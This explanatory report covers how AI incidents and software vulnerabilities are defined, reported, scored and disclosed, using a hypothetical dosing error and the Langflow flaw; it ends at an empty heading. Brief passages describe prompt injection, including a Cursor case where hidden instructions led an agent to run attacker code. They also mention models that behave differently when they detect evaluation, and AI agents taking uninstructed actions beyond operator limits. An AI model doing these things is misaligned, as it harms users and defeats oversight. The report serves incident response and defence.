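# Early warning and incident reporting for AI risks: how government alerts are issued and what makes them work

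## What counts as an AI incident, a flaw and an alert

Incident reporting for artificial intelligence (AI) means recording what goes wrong with AI systems and passing the record to people who can fix the fault, investigate it or protect others from it. Early warning is the public part of this, in which a government body learns of a danger in an AI product and tells users about it, ideally before most of them encounter it. Both practices borrow from older ones in software security, medicine and transport.

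AI incident reporting is new, and people who work on it still disagree about its basic terms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, spent more than 18 months on definitions. The resulting paper, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), still called "AI incident" an emerging term. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The choice of words has practical effects because a company may have to notify a government of an "incident" but not of a "hazard".

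### From signal to action

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells hospitals an AI tool that drafts discharge letters, including the list of medicines to take at home. A hospital pharmacist reading a draft notices a dose ten times too high. She corrects it, and the patient gets the right dose. Her observation is a signal, a first sign that something may be wrong. Signals can also come from automatic monitoring or tests.

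She sends a report to the company and the national health regulator, attaching the draft, the patient record behind it and the software's version number. An official at the regulator triages the report by asking whether the problem is genuine, whether anyone has reported it before, how bad it could get and who else runs the software. He then passes the case to a government laboratory that tests AI systems. Its staff run the tool on 20,000 made-up patient records and get ten letters with a misplaced decimal point, all from records that give the dose in micrograms. The regulator now has a finding, which is a checked statement of what goes wrong, in which versions and under what conditions.

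The regulator publishes an alert that names the product and the versions and tells hospitals to switch off the medicines list until the company releases a fix. At a hospital in another city, someone has to read the alert, work out whether the hospital uses the tool, and switch the list off. This is the action by the recipient, and the alert protects nobody at that hospital until it happens. The hospital then searches its old letters and finds an error that no pharmacist caught. The patient had come back a week later with an overdose. The hospital reports the case to the regulator. Such reports from recipients are the feedback, and this one leads the regulator to revise the alert and raise its severity.

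Any step in this chain can fail, and people at later steps usually cannot see a failure near the start. If the pharmacist had corrected the dose but not reported the error, the regulator would have had nothing to triage.

In this report, an alert is an official public warning about a present danger. An advisory is a longer document with technical detail and recommended steps. An order is legally binding on its recipient. Agencies also use their own labels. For example, the US National Security Agency (NSA)'s *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* repository holds advisories, information sheets, technical reports and operational risk notices.

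### Sharing, reporting and response

People often confuse three activities that serve this chain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of companies that build the most capable AI models, distinguished them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held on 14 May 2026.

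Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in many directions, to learn and to prevent incidents. The maker of the discharge tool would be sharing information if it told rival firms that its model makes errors with micrograms. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. The notice goes one way, usually from a company to a regulator, after the event and within a set period. Incident response means containing the damage, repairing the system and recovering, and it starts as soon as someone identifies the incident. The company's engineers would be responding when they disabled the medicines list and phoned the hospitals that used it.

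The Forum's slides also list mistakes that follow from mixing these up. A government can design a sharing scheme in which taking part triggers a legal duty to report, which gives companies a reason to share less. It can also pass a reporting mandate and assume that this gives it the ability to respond. The Forum has an interest here, since it runs a sharing channel for its members and takes no part in mandatory reporting. But its second warning is hard to dispute, because an authority with no staff to test a product can do little about a danger reported to it.

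The pharmacist's letter fits none of the three descriptions well. No law obliged her to write, and she works for neither the developer nor an authority. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such informal reports, which range from bug reports to police and news reports, from formal notification, and treats them as part of incident detection. From here on, "report" on its own covers both kinds.

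### Flaws, hazards, near misses and incidents

"Flaw" is the broadest of the basic terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that proposes a common reporting form, defines it as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. The definition requires neither intent to harm nor actual harm, so the discharge tool had a flaw from the day the company shipped it.

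A vulnerability, in the sense used here, is a narrower term. It means a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker can exploit. Software security has a mature system for reporting vulnerabilities, built around a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), but some AI problems do not fit it. *To Err is AI* (2024) gives two cases in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. Nobody had attacked anything, but the lawyers, their clients and the court were all harmed. Of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, four list only vulnerabilities as their scope: Anthropic's, Google's, one of OpenAI's two, and that of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Read strictly, those scopes would exclude an error such as a misplaced decimal point.

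A hazard is something that could cause harm but has not. The OECD's definition covers any event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is a kind of hazard, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

What, then, is an incident? For the OECD it is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Perset and Aranda list four kinds of harm:

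- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The list of harms is broad, including psychological harm, which counts as damage to health, and reputational harm. A developer could cause an incident before releasing anything, for instance by infringing copyright during training. But the harm must have actually happened, and Perset and Aranda expressly classify near misses as hazards.

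The AI Incident Database, an independent public collection, defines incidents differently. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The test for the system's role is roughly whether the same harm would probably have happened without it. An event is a near harm if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone and something outside the system broke the chain. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the database counts a near harm, but if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count because a built-in safeguard worked as intended.

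On a plain reading, the two sets of rules sort the discharge tool's error like this:

| What happens to the wrong dose | OECD definition | AI Incident Database guide |
|---|---|---|
| Testers see it in a laboratory, and the draft goes no further | Hazard, if harm was plausible | An "issue" at most |
| The software's own dose check blocks the letter | Hazard, on the same condition | Usually no near harm, so no incident |
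| A pharmacist catches it before the patient leaves | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| A patient takes the dose and falls ill | Incident | Incident |

The third row is where the choice of definition changes the statistics. Under the OECD's definition, there would have been no incident to count on the day of the pharmacist's catch. The database would have had one, provided that somebody had published an account of it, since its editors work only from public documents. In an older set of labels for 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, 41 entries had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and the labellers could not tell for the other 44. A rule that counted only harm would certainly exclude the 15 near misses. The 44 unclear cases may be a bigger problem, because they suggest that public sources often don't show whether harm occurred, which is what the OECD's distinction depends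 on.

The OECD records near misses as hazards. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to classify news articles as describing incidents or hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, when articles about one event disagree, the event takes the most common label among them, so an event that first looked like an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a danger. The monitor's combined total of incidents and hazards does not match the AI Incident Database's count, because OECD hazards also include ongoing risks that have not yet led to any event. The database classifies those separately as "issues", a category that *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced after a backlog of such submissions had built up in the review queue.

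A harm threshold is easier to write into law and means fewer reports for companies to file and authorities to read. But an authority that relies on it learns of the dose error only after a patient becomes ill. Sidhu and colleagues find that most policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the European Union's AI Act, are based on harm that has already occurred, and that recent laws define their own narrower categories that trigger a duty to report.

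Incidents can also be divided by the AI system's role in them. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the same NIST workshop, separates attacks on an AI system from cases where its misuse or malfunction causes harm. The paper's working definition for attacks, taken from cybersecurity, includes an occurrence that only "imminently jeopardizes" a system or its data, while misuse and malfunction count only if harm has occurred. If thieves were about to copy a model, that would count as an incident, but the near-overdose would not. In October 2026, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST and two other US agencies added the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. They also added a matching term for near misses.

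### Who receives reports and issues alerts

Five kinds of body appear along the chain.

- Cybersecurity agencies and computer emergency response teams (CERTs) take in reports of vulnerabilities and attacks, coordinate the response and publish technical warnings. In the United States the lead civilian agency is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
- AI testing institutes examine models and can turn somebody's report into a finding.
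- Market and sector regulators, such as those for medical devices or cars, can demand information and in many cases order a product off the market.
- Data-protection authorities step in when an AI system exposes or misuses personal data.
- Independent databases collect public accounts of incidents. They cannot compel anyone to do anything, but they give researchers something to count.

The US testing institute, part of NIST, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until 2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. Both terms refer to the same technology.

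### Why testing before release cannot replace reporting

The company did not find the decimal error before selling the tool. Developers now commonly test their systems before release, which stops some errors from reaching users. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, explains why other errors will still reach them.

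Tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do. If the company's test records all gave doses in milligrams, it could have run a million tests without seeing the error. AI systems also often give different outputs for the same input, so a clean test run is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. Suppose a tool goes wrong at random once in 100,000 letters and its maker tests 10,000. The chance of seeing no error is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90 per cent. Over ten million letters, hospitals can expect about a hundred wrong ones. More troublingly, researchers have found models that can detect when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in use.

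Automatic monitoring after release catches some incidents, but people still have to report others. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents. Those incidents arose in running a service, which operators have strong reason to watch closely. Automated monitoring is much less likely to detect a wrong dose in a letter that has already been sent, so the share reported by people could well be higher for such errors, though the figure doesn't establish that. Japan's AI Safety Institute bases its incident response framework on the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and asks organisations to strengthen detection alongside prevention.

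Reports also improve the tests. Once the regulator publishes its finding, the company and its competitors can add records with doses in micrograms to the tests that every later version of their systems must pass.

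## How software vulnerabilities are reported, numbered and published

The software security field has handled reports from outsiders for much longer than the AI field has. Its public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE, has grown from 321 entries in 1999 to more than 300,000 now (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*).

That catalogue does not cover errors like a wrong dose in a discharge letter, but it does cover ordinary software vulnerabilities in AI products. One of these, in Langflow, a popular open-source tool for building AI agents, went through almost every step of the reporting process in 2025. It let anyone who could reach a Langflow server over the network run their own code on it without logging in.

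### From the finder to a CVE number

The people who find software flaws are often security researchers, some of whom work for firms that sell security testing. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes later, on an agreed schedule. The period of secrecy, called an embargo, gives the maker time to write a fix. If a flaw is published before a fix exists, users can do little except switch the product off or block access to it, while attackers can start working on an attack at once. An embargo needs an end date, or the maker could ignore the report for years. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the maker has a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, generally allows 90 days.

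If a maker doesn't answer, or the flaw is in a component that dozens of companies have built into their products, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which contacts the makers and tries to hold them all to one publication date. CERT/CC accepts reports about anyone's systems, whereas the AI developers' channels in the survey by Longpre and colleagues accept reports only about the developer's own. CERT/CC's form has 13 required fields. It lets the reporter stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 surveyed channels allow.

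A flaw needs a CVE identifier before it is published, such as CVE-2025-3248 for the one in Langflow. Several hundred organisations worldwide, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can issue these identifiers. They include national CERTs, security firms and large software makers, which number flaws in their own products. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, runs the programme for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and can number flaws that no other authority covers.

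The identifier's main use is to show when different sources are describing the same flaw. Without it, a maker's bulletin, a news story and a scanning tool might describe one flaw in three different ways, and an administrator might fix it once and believe two more remained. The identifier's public record describes the flaw, names the affected product and versions, and links to further information.

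### Severity, likelihood and known exploitation

An administrator with 400 unpatched flaws needs to know which to fix first. Three tools help with this decision, each by providing different information that an identifier doesn't include.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), gives the Langflow flaw 9.8 under version 3.1 of the system. The score has two parts. The first is how easy the flaw is to exploit. An attacker can reach it over a network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and doesn't have to trick a user into doing anything (0.85). The formula multiplies these values by a constant:

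8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The second part is the damage. A successful attacker can read the data, change it and take the server down. Each of these counts as a high impact, with a value of 0.56:

6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The sum is 9.76, which the system rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker had needed an ordinary user's login, the third value in the first line would have been 0.62 and the score 8.8.

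This base score describes the flaw in general. It does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or whether a particular organisation's server faces the internet or holds anything valuable. CVSS has optional measures for these factors, but each organisation has to work out the ones that depend on its own systems.

Choosing the inputs also requires judgement. For the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), two of three cybersecurity specialists independently scored each vulnerability in a random sample. Of the 69 vulnerabilities completed, the two raters chose identical inputs for eight, or 12 per cent. That figure probably overstates the problem, because two raters can differ on one input and still end up with similar scores, and NIST replied that its own analysts train for several months and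 double-check every score. Still, the scores are not precise enough to justify a rule that treats 8.9 and 9.0 differently.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes a daily score for each CVE entry, using a statistical model trained on past exploitation. If 100 vulnerabilities each score 0.02, observers should see attacks on about two of them. EPSS does not measure how much damage an attack would do. It also depends on what sensors detect, so a careful attacker who targets three victims may not appear in the data.

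CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, started in 2021, lists flaws that CISA has evidence attackers have used. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety, since exploitation can go unnoticed. Civilian federal agencies must by law fix each listed flaw by a deadline, which was typically two weeks under the original order, BOD 22-01. Agencies also had to report their progress, though according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, those that missed a deadline faced no penalty.

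The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, collects much of this information. It copies each new CVE record within about an hour, and its analysts then enrich the record by adding a severity score where needed, the type of weakness, useful links, and the affected products and versions in a standard machine-readable form. The product data take the most work and may be the most useful part, because security tools use them to match a new flaw automatically to the software an organisation runs.

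### The Langflow flaw from report to listing

Horizon3, a US security-testing company, found the flaw. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) gives the company's account, with dates. The later dates below come from the CVE record and from a copy of the flaw's change log, ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Days since report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | 0 | Horizon3 reports the flaw to Langflow through a security form on GitHub, the site that hosts its code |
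| 26 February | 4 | DataStax, a company that backs Langflow, acknowledges the report |
| 5 March | 11 | Developers merge a fix into the public code |
| 10 March | 16 | Horizon3 asks MITRE for a CVE identifier |
| 31 March | 37 | Langflow 1.3.0 comes out with the fix |
| 2 April | 39 | Horizon3 asks VulnCheck, another numbering authority |
| 3 April | 40 | VulnCheck assigns the identifier |
| 7 April | 44 | The CVE record becomes public |
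| 9 April | 46 | A third party publishes a working exploit, and Horizon3 publishes its account |
| 5 May | 72 | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue |
| 7 May | 74 | The change log gains a weakness type and labels for the links |

The developers had a fix in 11 days, which is quick, but Horizon3, which found the vulnerability, had to push for it. After two days without an answer, Horizon3 opened a public ticket asking the developers to look at its private one. It then tried HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies, and finally email, which got a reply. HackerOne's staff did not get to the report until 17 March, 12 days after the fix. Someone who had filed only there, or who had given up after the first silence, would have got a result much later.

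Most users could not install the fix as part of a normal release for another 26 days. During that time, anyone who followed Langflow's public code could see what the developers had changed and work out why. Open-source projects often face this problem because publishing the fix partly breaks the embargo.

The CVE identifier was also delayed. MITRE had not issued one 23 days after the request, whereas VulnCheck issued one in a day. Users could already have installed version 1.3.0 by then, but they would have had no CVE entry showing that the update was important.

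CISA listed the Langflow flaw 26 days after the exploit became public, partly because it adds a flaw to its catalogue only after seeing evidence that attackers have used it. An administrator who patched only what CISA had listed would have left a Langflow server vulnerable for 35 days after the fix was released. Sunkavally, citing the scanning company Censys, reported that more than 500 Langflow servers were exposed to the internet in early April.

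### Laws that bring the state in early

No government agency appears in Horizon3's timeline. The European Union and China have both passed laws that require makers to report some vulnerabilities to the government, and the laws differ mainly in which vulnerabilities they cover.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out three stages:

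- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
- a notification with general information and an initial assessment, within 72 hours of becoming aware
- a final report, due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available in the case of a vulnerability, or within one month of the 72-hour notification in the case of an incident

A manufacturer that takes six months to write a patch therefore doesn't have to file its final report on the vulnerability until two weeks after the patch is ready. Manufacturers file each report once, through a single online platform, and it goes to ENISA and to the CERT of one member state, usually the one where the manufacturer has its main base. That CERT passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, and may delay only in exceptional circumstances. Manufacturers must also inform affected users,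 though they may withhold technical details that would help attackers. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the European Commission's guidance is that a company must assess every signal immediately. The company "becomes aware", and the 24 hours begin, once that first assessment establishes with sufficient certainty that someone is exploiting the flaw, even if the cause and the extent of the damage are still unknown. The company doesn't have to keep staff on duty at weekends, and a support ticket that arrives out of hours and goes unnoticed does not start the 24 hours.

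Aurimas Bakas, chief executive of the software company Copla, takes a stricter view in Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn’t stop for weekends* (2026). He says a company knows about an attack as soon as a customer tells an account manager, even if its security team has heard nothing. This probably reads too much into the guidance, but it is sensible advice, since a company cannot assess such messages if its staff never pass them on.

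Evidence on the first two months comes mostly from people who sell to manufacturers or their customers. Bakas reports that the platform launched with a web form that required multi-factor login, so a company has to check that whoever is on call has an account and can use it from home. He also thinks companies underestimate how many old versions of their products are still in use, and the reporting duty covers those too. Jones, in *Cyber resilience reporting*, notes that the start date "passed quietly". He objects that in many companies the engineers who write the 24-hour notice also have to find and fix the flaw. The staged design partly addresses this, because the early warning needs only the minimum information available.

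The law's scope is a bigger limitation for AI. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law generally doesn't cover standalone cloud services unless they contribute to a product's main function. It would normally cover an AI tool that customers download and run, but may well not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

China's rule is older and covers far more flaws. Since 1 September 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The same regulations restrict publication before a fix is ready and forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry also expects companies to report flaws they find in other people's products. In late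 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months for not reporting the flaw to it promptly.

Critics object that this gives the Chinese state a steady supply of unpatched flaws, which its hackers can use before they are fixed. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how vulnerability reports pass from the ministry to other organisations, including some with ties to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* linked the rule to an increase in attacks by China-based groups using previously unknown flaws.

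Defenders of the rule reply that a government cannot protect hospitals and power grids from flaws it doesn't know about, and that the regulations also require makers to fix flaws promptly and tell users. Other governments also want to learn of flaws early, and some keep flaws for their own use. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding which flaws found by its agencies to disclose and which to keep. Microsoft also bases its argument largely on timing and does not link a particular attack to a particular report.

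The reply has merit, but it justifies only some of the reporting that China's rule requires. To warn hospitals about attacks under way, a government needs to know which flaws attackers are using, and the EU's law requires manufacturers to report only those. At least one attacker already knows about such a flaw when it is reported, so a state would gain relatively little by misusing the report. China's ministry also receives reports of flaws that may be unknown to every attacker, and these are far more valuable for espionage.

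The EU's version still creates a collection of information about unpatched flaws that attackers would want to steal. Dozens of security specialists made that complaint in an open letter in October 2023, while the law was in draft. The provision for delaying distribution partly addresses it.

### Money, backlog and the flood of 2026

For about a day in April 2025, the CVE programme seemed at risk of stopping. MITRE warned that its federal funding would run out the next day, and CISA extended the contract that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. According to The Record, the contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension lasted 11 months, until March 2026. A lapse could have stopped MITRE from issuing new identifiers and supporting the other organisations that issue them, though existing entries would have remained.

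The scare led some members of the programme's board to announce a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take it over. Kent Landfield, one of the foundation's officers, called the programme "too important to be vulnerable itself" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*, 2025). A few weeks later, ENISA opened a European vulnerability database, which EU law had called for since 2022. Rival catalogues would protect against the failure of one sponsor, but they could also bring back the confusion over names that CVE was meant to end.

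The CVE programme avoided a second funding crisis in March 2026. CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that month that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to its sources, the programme now had a protected line in CISA's budget. CSO found in the minutes that the programme's board had been told in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March". But even board members have not seen the contract's terms, according to daily.dev's summary of the article. The programme is used worldwide but still depends on a single US government agency.

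In February 2024, NIST's contract for the analysts who enrich CVE records in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) ran out, and the work almost stopped. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that NIST had known since July 2022 that it would need a new contractor. CISA, which had paid about half of the database's costs in the 2023 financial year, did not renew its contribution for 2024. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, but the backlog grew from about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

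The delays also affected urgent flaws. The Inspector General's staff looked at 226 vulnerabilities that had entered the KEV catalogue before NIST had analysed them, and judged that enrichment came late for 34 per cent. They used a strict standard of one weekday, but federal agencies had only about two weeks to patch. Meanwhile, CISA had set up its own enrichment programme. NIST and CISA used the same contractor and duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

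In April 2026 NIST announced that its analysts would no longer try to add details to every CVE record, only to those that met certain criteria (NIST, 2026). Every record would still appear in the database. Flaws in the KEV catalogue and in software that NIST classes as critical get priority. NIST also stopped routinely scoring flaws that a numbering authority had already scored, and moved unfinished records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, said, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

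NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but the number of new records grew even faster. According to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), the CVE programme had published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by 18 September, roughly 257 a day, and one forecast put the year's total at about 96,000. At their 2025 pace, NIST's analysts would enrich fewer than half of those.

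SC Media names AI models that can find vulnerabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as one cause of the rise in submissions. AI can't explain the whole rise, since submissions had already grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, much of it before models were good at this work. But growth seems to have sped up during 2026. Submissions in the first quarter were about a third higher than a year earlier. In May the Inspector General projected more than 60,000 for the year, and the programme passed that total with more than three months left. This fits a growing contribution from AI, though the totals don't separate flaws that AI found from the rest.

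A flaw in a little-known AI tool can therefore get a number but little other information. If the numbering authority doesn't list the affected versions in a form that scanners can read, and the flaw doesn't meet NIST's criteria, a hospital's security software may never match the entry to the program on the hospital's server. VulnCheck's part of the Langflow record avoids this problem because it now contains both a severity score and a machine-readable version range. In August 2025 nearly 80 per cent of participants in the CVE programme were supplying scores. Product data are harder to supply, and the Inspector General found that even large organisations struggled to meet NIST's format. CISA stopped producing such data in December 2024, partly because producing them took so long.

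CISA has responded to the large number of reported flaws by asking federal agencies to do less about most of them and to move much faster on a few. CISA (2026) announced the order, BOD 26-04, on 10 June 2026, and warned that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. Agencies now have to consider four things: whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. According to Paubox, an agency has three days to fix a flaw if all four point to high risk, and two weeks or two months for less risky flaws. In the most serious cases, it must also check whether anyone broke in before the patch.

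The Langflow flaw would meet the strictest test on any server open to the internet, because it is in the KEV catalogue and CISA classes it in the CVE record as automatable, with total technical impact. An agency that still had the flaw on such a server would have three days to deal with it.

Agencies have 180 days from the order to meet the new timelines, according to Ground News' *CISA Directive Revamps How Agencies Prioritize Vulnerable Systems*, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for its matching rules. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often. He is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them, CyberScoop reported.

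## How flaws in AI models are disclosed, and where the software model stops fitting

The Langflow flaw was a mistake in ordinary program code, which its developers could find and rewrite. The wrong dose in the hypothetical discharge letters is harder to fix. The tool's program may run exactly as its engineers intended while the language model inside it misplaces a decimal point. The error comes from the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and engineers cannot identify which ones caused it.

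Some flaws have features of both model misbehaviour and ordinary software vulnerabilities. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them. Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, had a flaw of this kind that let attackers run their own code through its agent. The company patched it and published an advisory, as Piao, Li and Woods report in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). The usual disclosure process could handle this flaw because, although the model's behaviour was the cause, the result was a break-in that any security team would recognise.

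CERT/CC considered early on whether flaws in machine learning could be handled like other software vulnerabilities. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) presents a thought experiment in which these flaws receive CVE identifiers. Academic researchers already knew a lot about such flaws, but Spring saw no clear line of communication between the researchers and the people who run systems that use machine learning. CVE identifiers might help to create one.

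In 2023 Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, set up an AI security response team, the first in the world according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. A year later Allen Householder and colleagues published CERT/CC's lessons from coordinating the disclosure of machine-learning vulnerabilities. Citing that work, Longpre and colleagues observe that coordinators have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities within their existing procedures, and that the reporting of AI flaws remains fragmented and inconsistent. They also count only two machine-learning entries in CVE, from 2020 and 2023. They presumably mean flaws in models themselves, since CVE also lists flaws in AI software such as Langflow.

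### Comparing a model flaw with a software flaw

A good software advisory states the affected products and versions, the root cause, the severity, whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and the available fixes. This list comes from cyber agencies' guidance, covered in TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*. Several of these items are hard to supply for a flaw in a model's behaviour.

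Langflow's users could compare the version number of their own copy with 1.3.0. But most people use AI models on the developer's servers, where the developer can change a model without users noticing. Even a version number may not be enough to identify what someone used. Anthropic's Claude comes in several families and versions, has optional modes, and is available on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and, because laws differ between places, where the reporter is. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

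Reproducing the fault is also harder, because a model's outputs vary. In the hypothetical laboratory test, ten of 20,000 letters were wrong, or one in 2,000. If the company checked the finding by generating 100 letters from similar records, the chance of seeing no error would be (1 − 1/2,000)^100, or about 95 per cent. It would need about 6,000 letters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But all ten errors came from records that gave the dose in micrograms. If the test included 400 such records, one in 40 produced an error, and the company would need only about 120 letters from records of that kind to have the same chance of seeing one. The finder of a model flaw can therefore help the maker greatly by reporting the number of attempts, the failure rate and the narrowest conditions that produce the fault.

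*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposes a procedure for such cases. It includes extended model cards (documents describing what a model is for), automated checks of reports, and a panel to settle disputes. In *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, AI Village called these changes the minimum needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning, and acknowledged that they were mostly untested. Organisers tried some of them at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in 2024. Participants received model cards stating each model's purpose and scope, and wrote reports with statistical evidence. Independent adjudicators handled the disputes. Longpre and colleagues take the event as proof that structured outside testing is feasible at scale, though a conference with willing participants is an easier setting than a company's day-to-day handling of reports.

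There may also be no patch. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you for AI*, repairing a model may require retraining it, which usually means taking it offline and can make it worse at its normal work. Sometimes repair isn't feasible. Even then, the maker may be able to block the harm. For example, the company behind the discharge tool could add a small program that compares every dose with the patient's record. The model would still make the error, but hospitals that installed the check would be much safer, and an advisory could tell hospitals to install it.

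A flaw found in one AI product may also exist in products from companies the finder has never heard of. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the Software Engineering Institute, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors have it. Conventional software can share flaws too, as Log4j showed, but an administrator can look for the shared component. AI companies don't always disclose whose model their product uses. Some attacks also work on models from several developers, so a list of components would not show everyone who is affected.

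CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* reduces coordinated disclosure to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when? For the discharge tool, those who need to know could include the tool's maker, the developer of the underlying model, other companies that use the model, and the hospitals. The finder usually has to contact them all. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Companies that receive a report may also fail to act on it. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that told several companies about an attack that worked on their commercial language systems. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

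The hardest question is whether the harm is a security matter. A security team could fairly reply that handling a report of a model giving a wrong dose is outside its role, as long as the company has somewhere else to send the report.

### What AI companies accept

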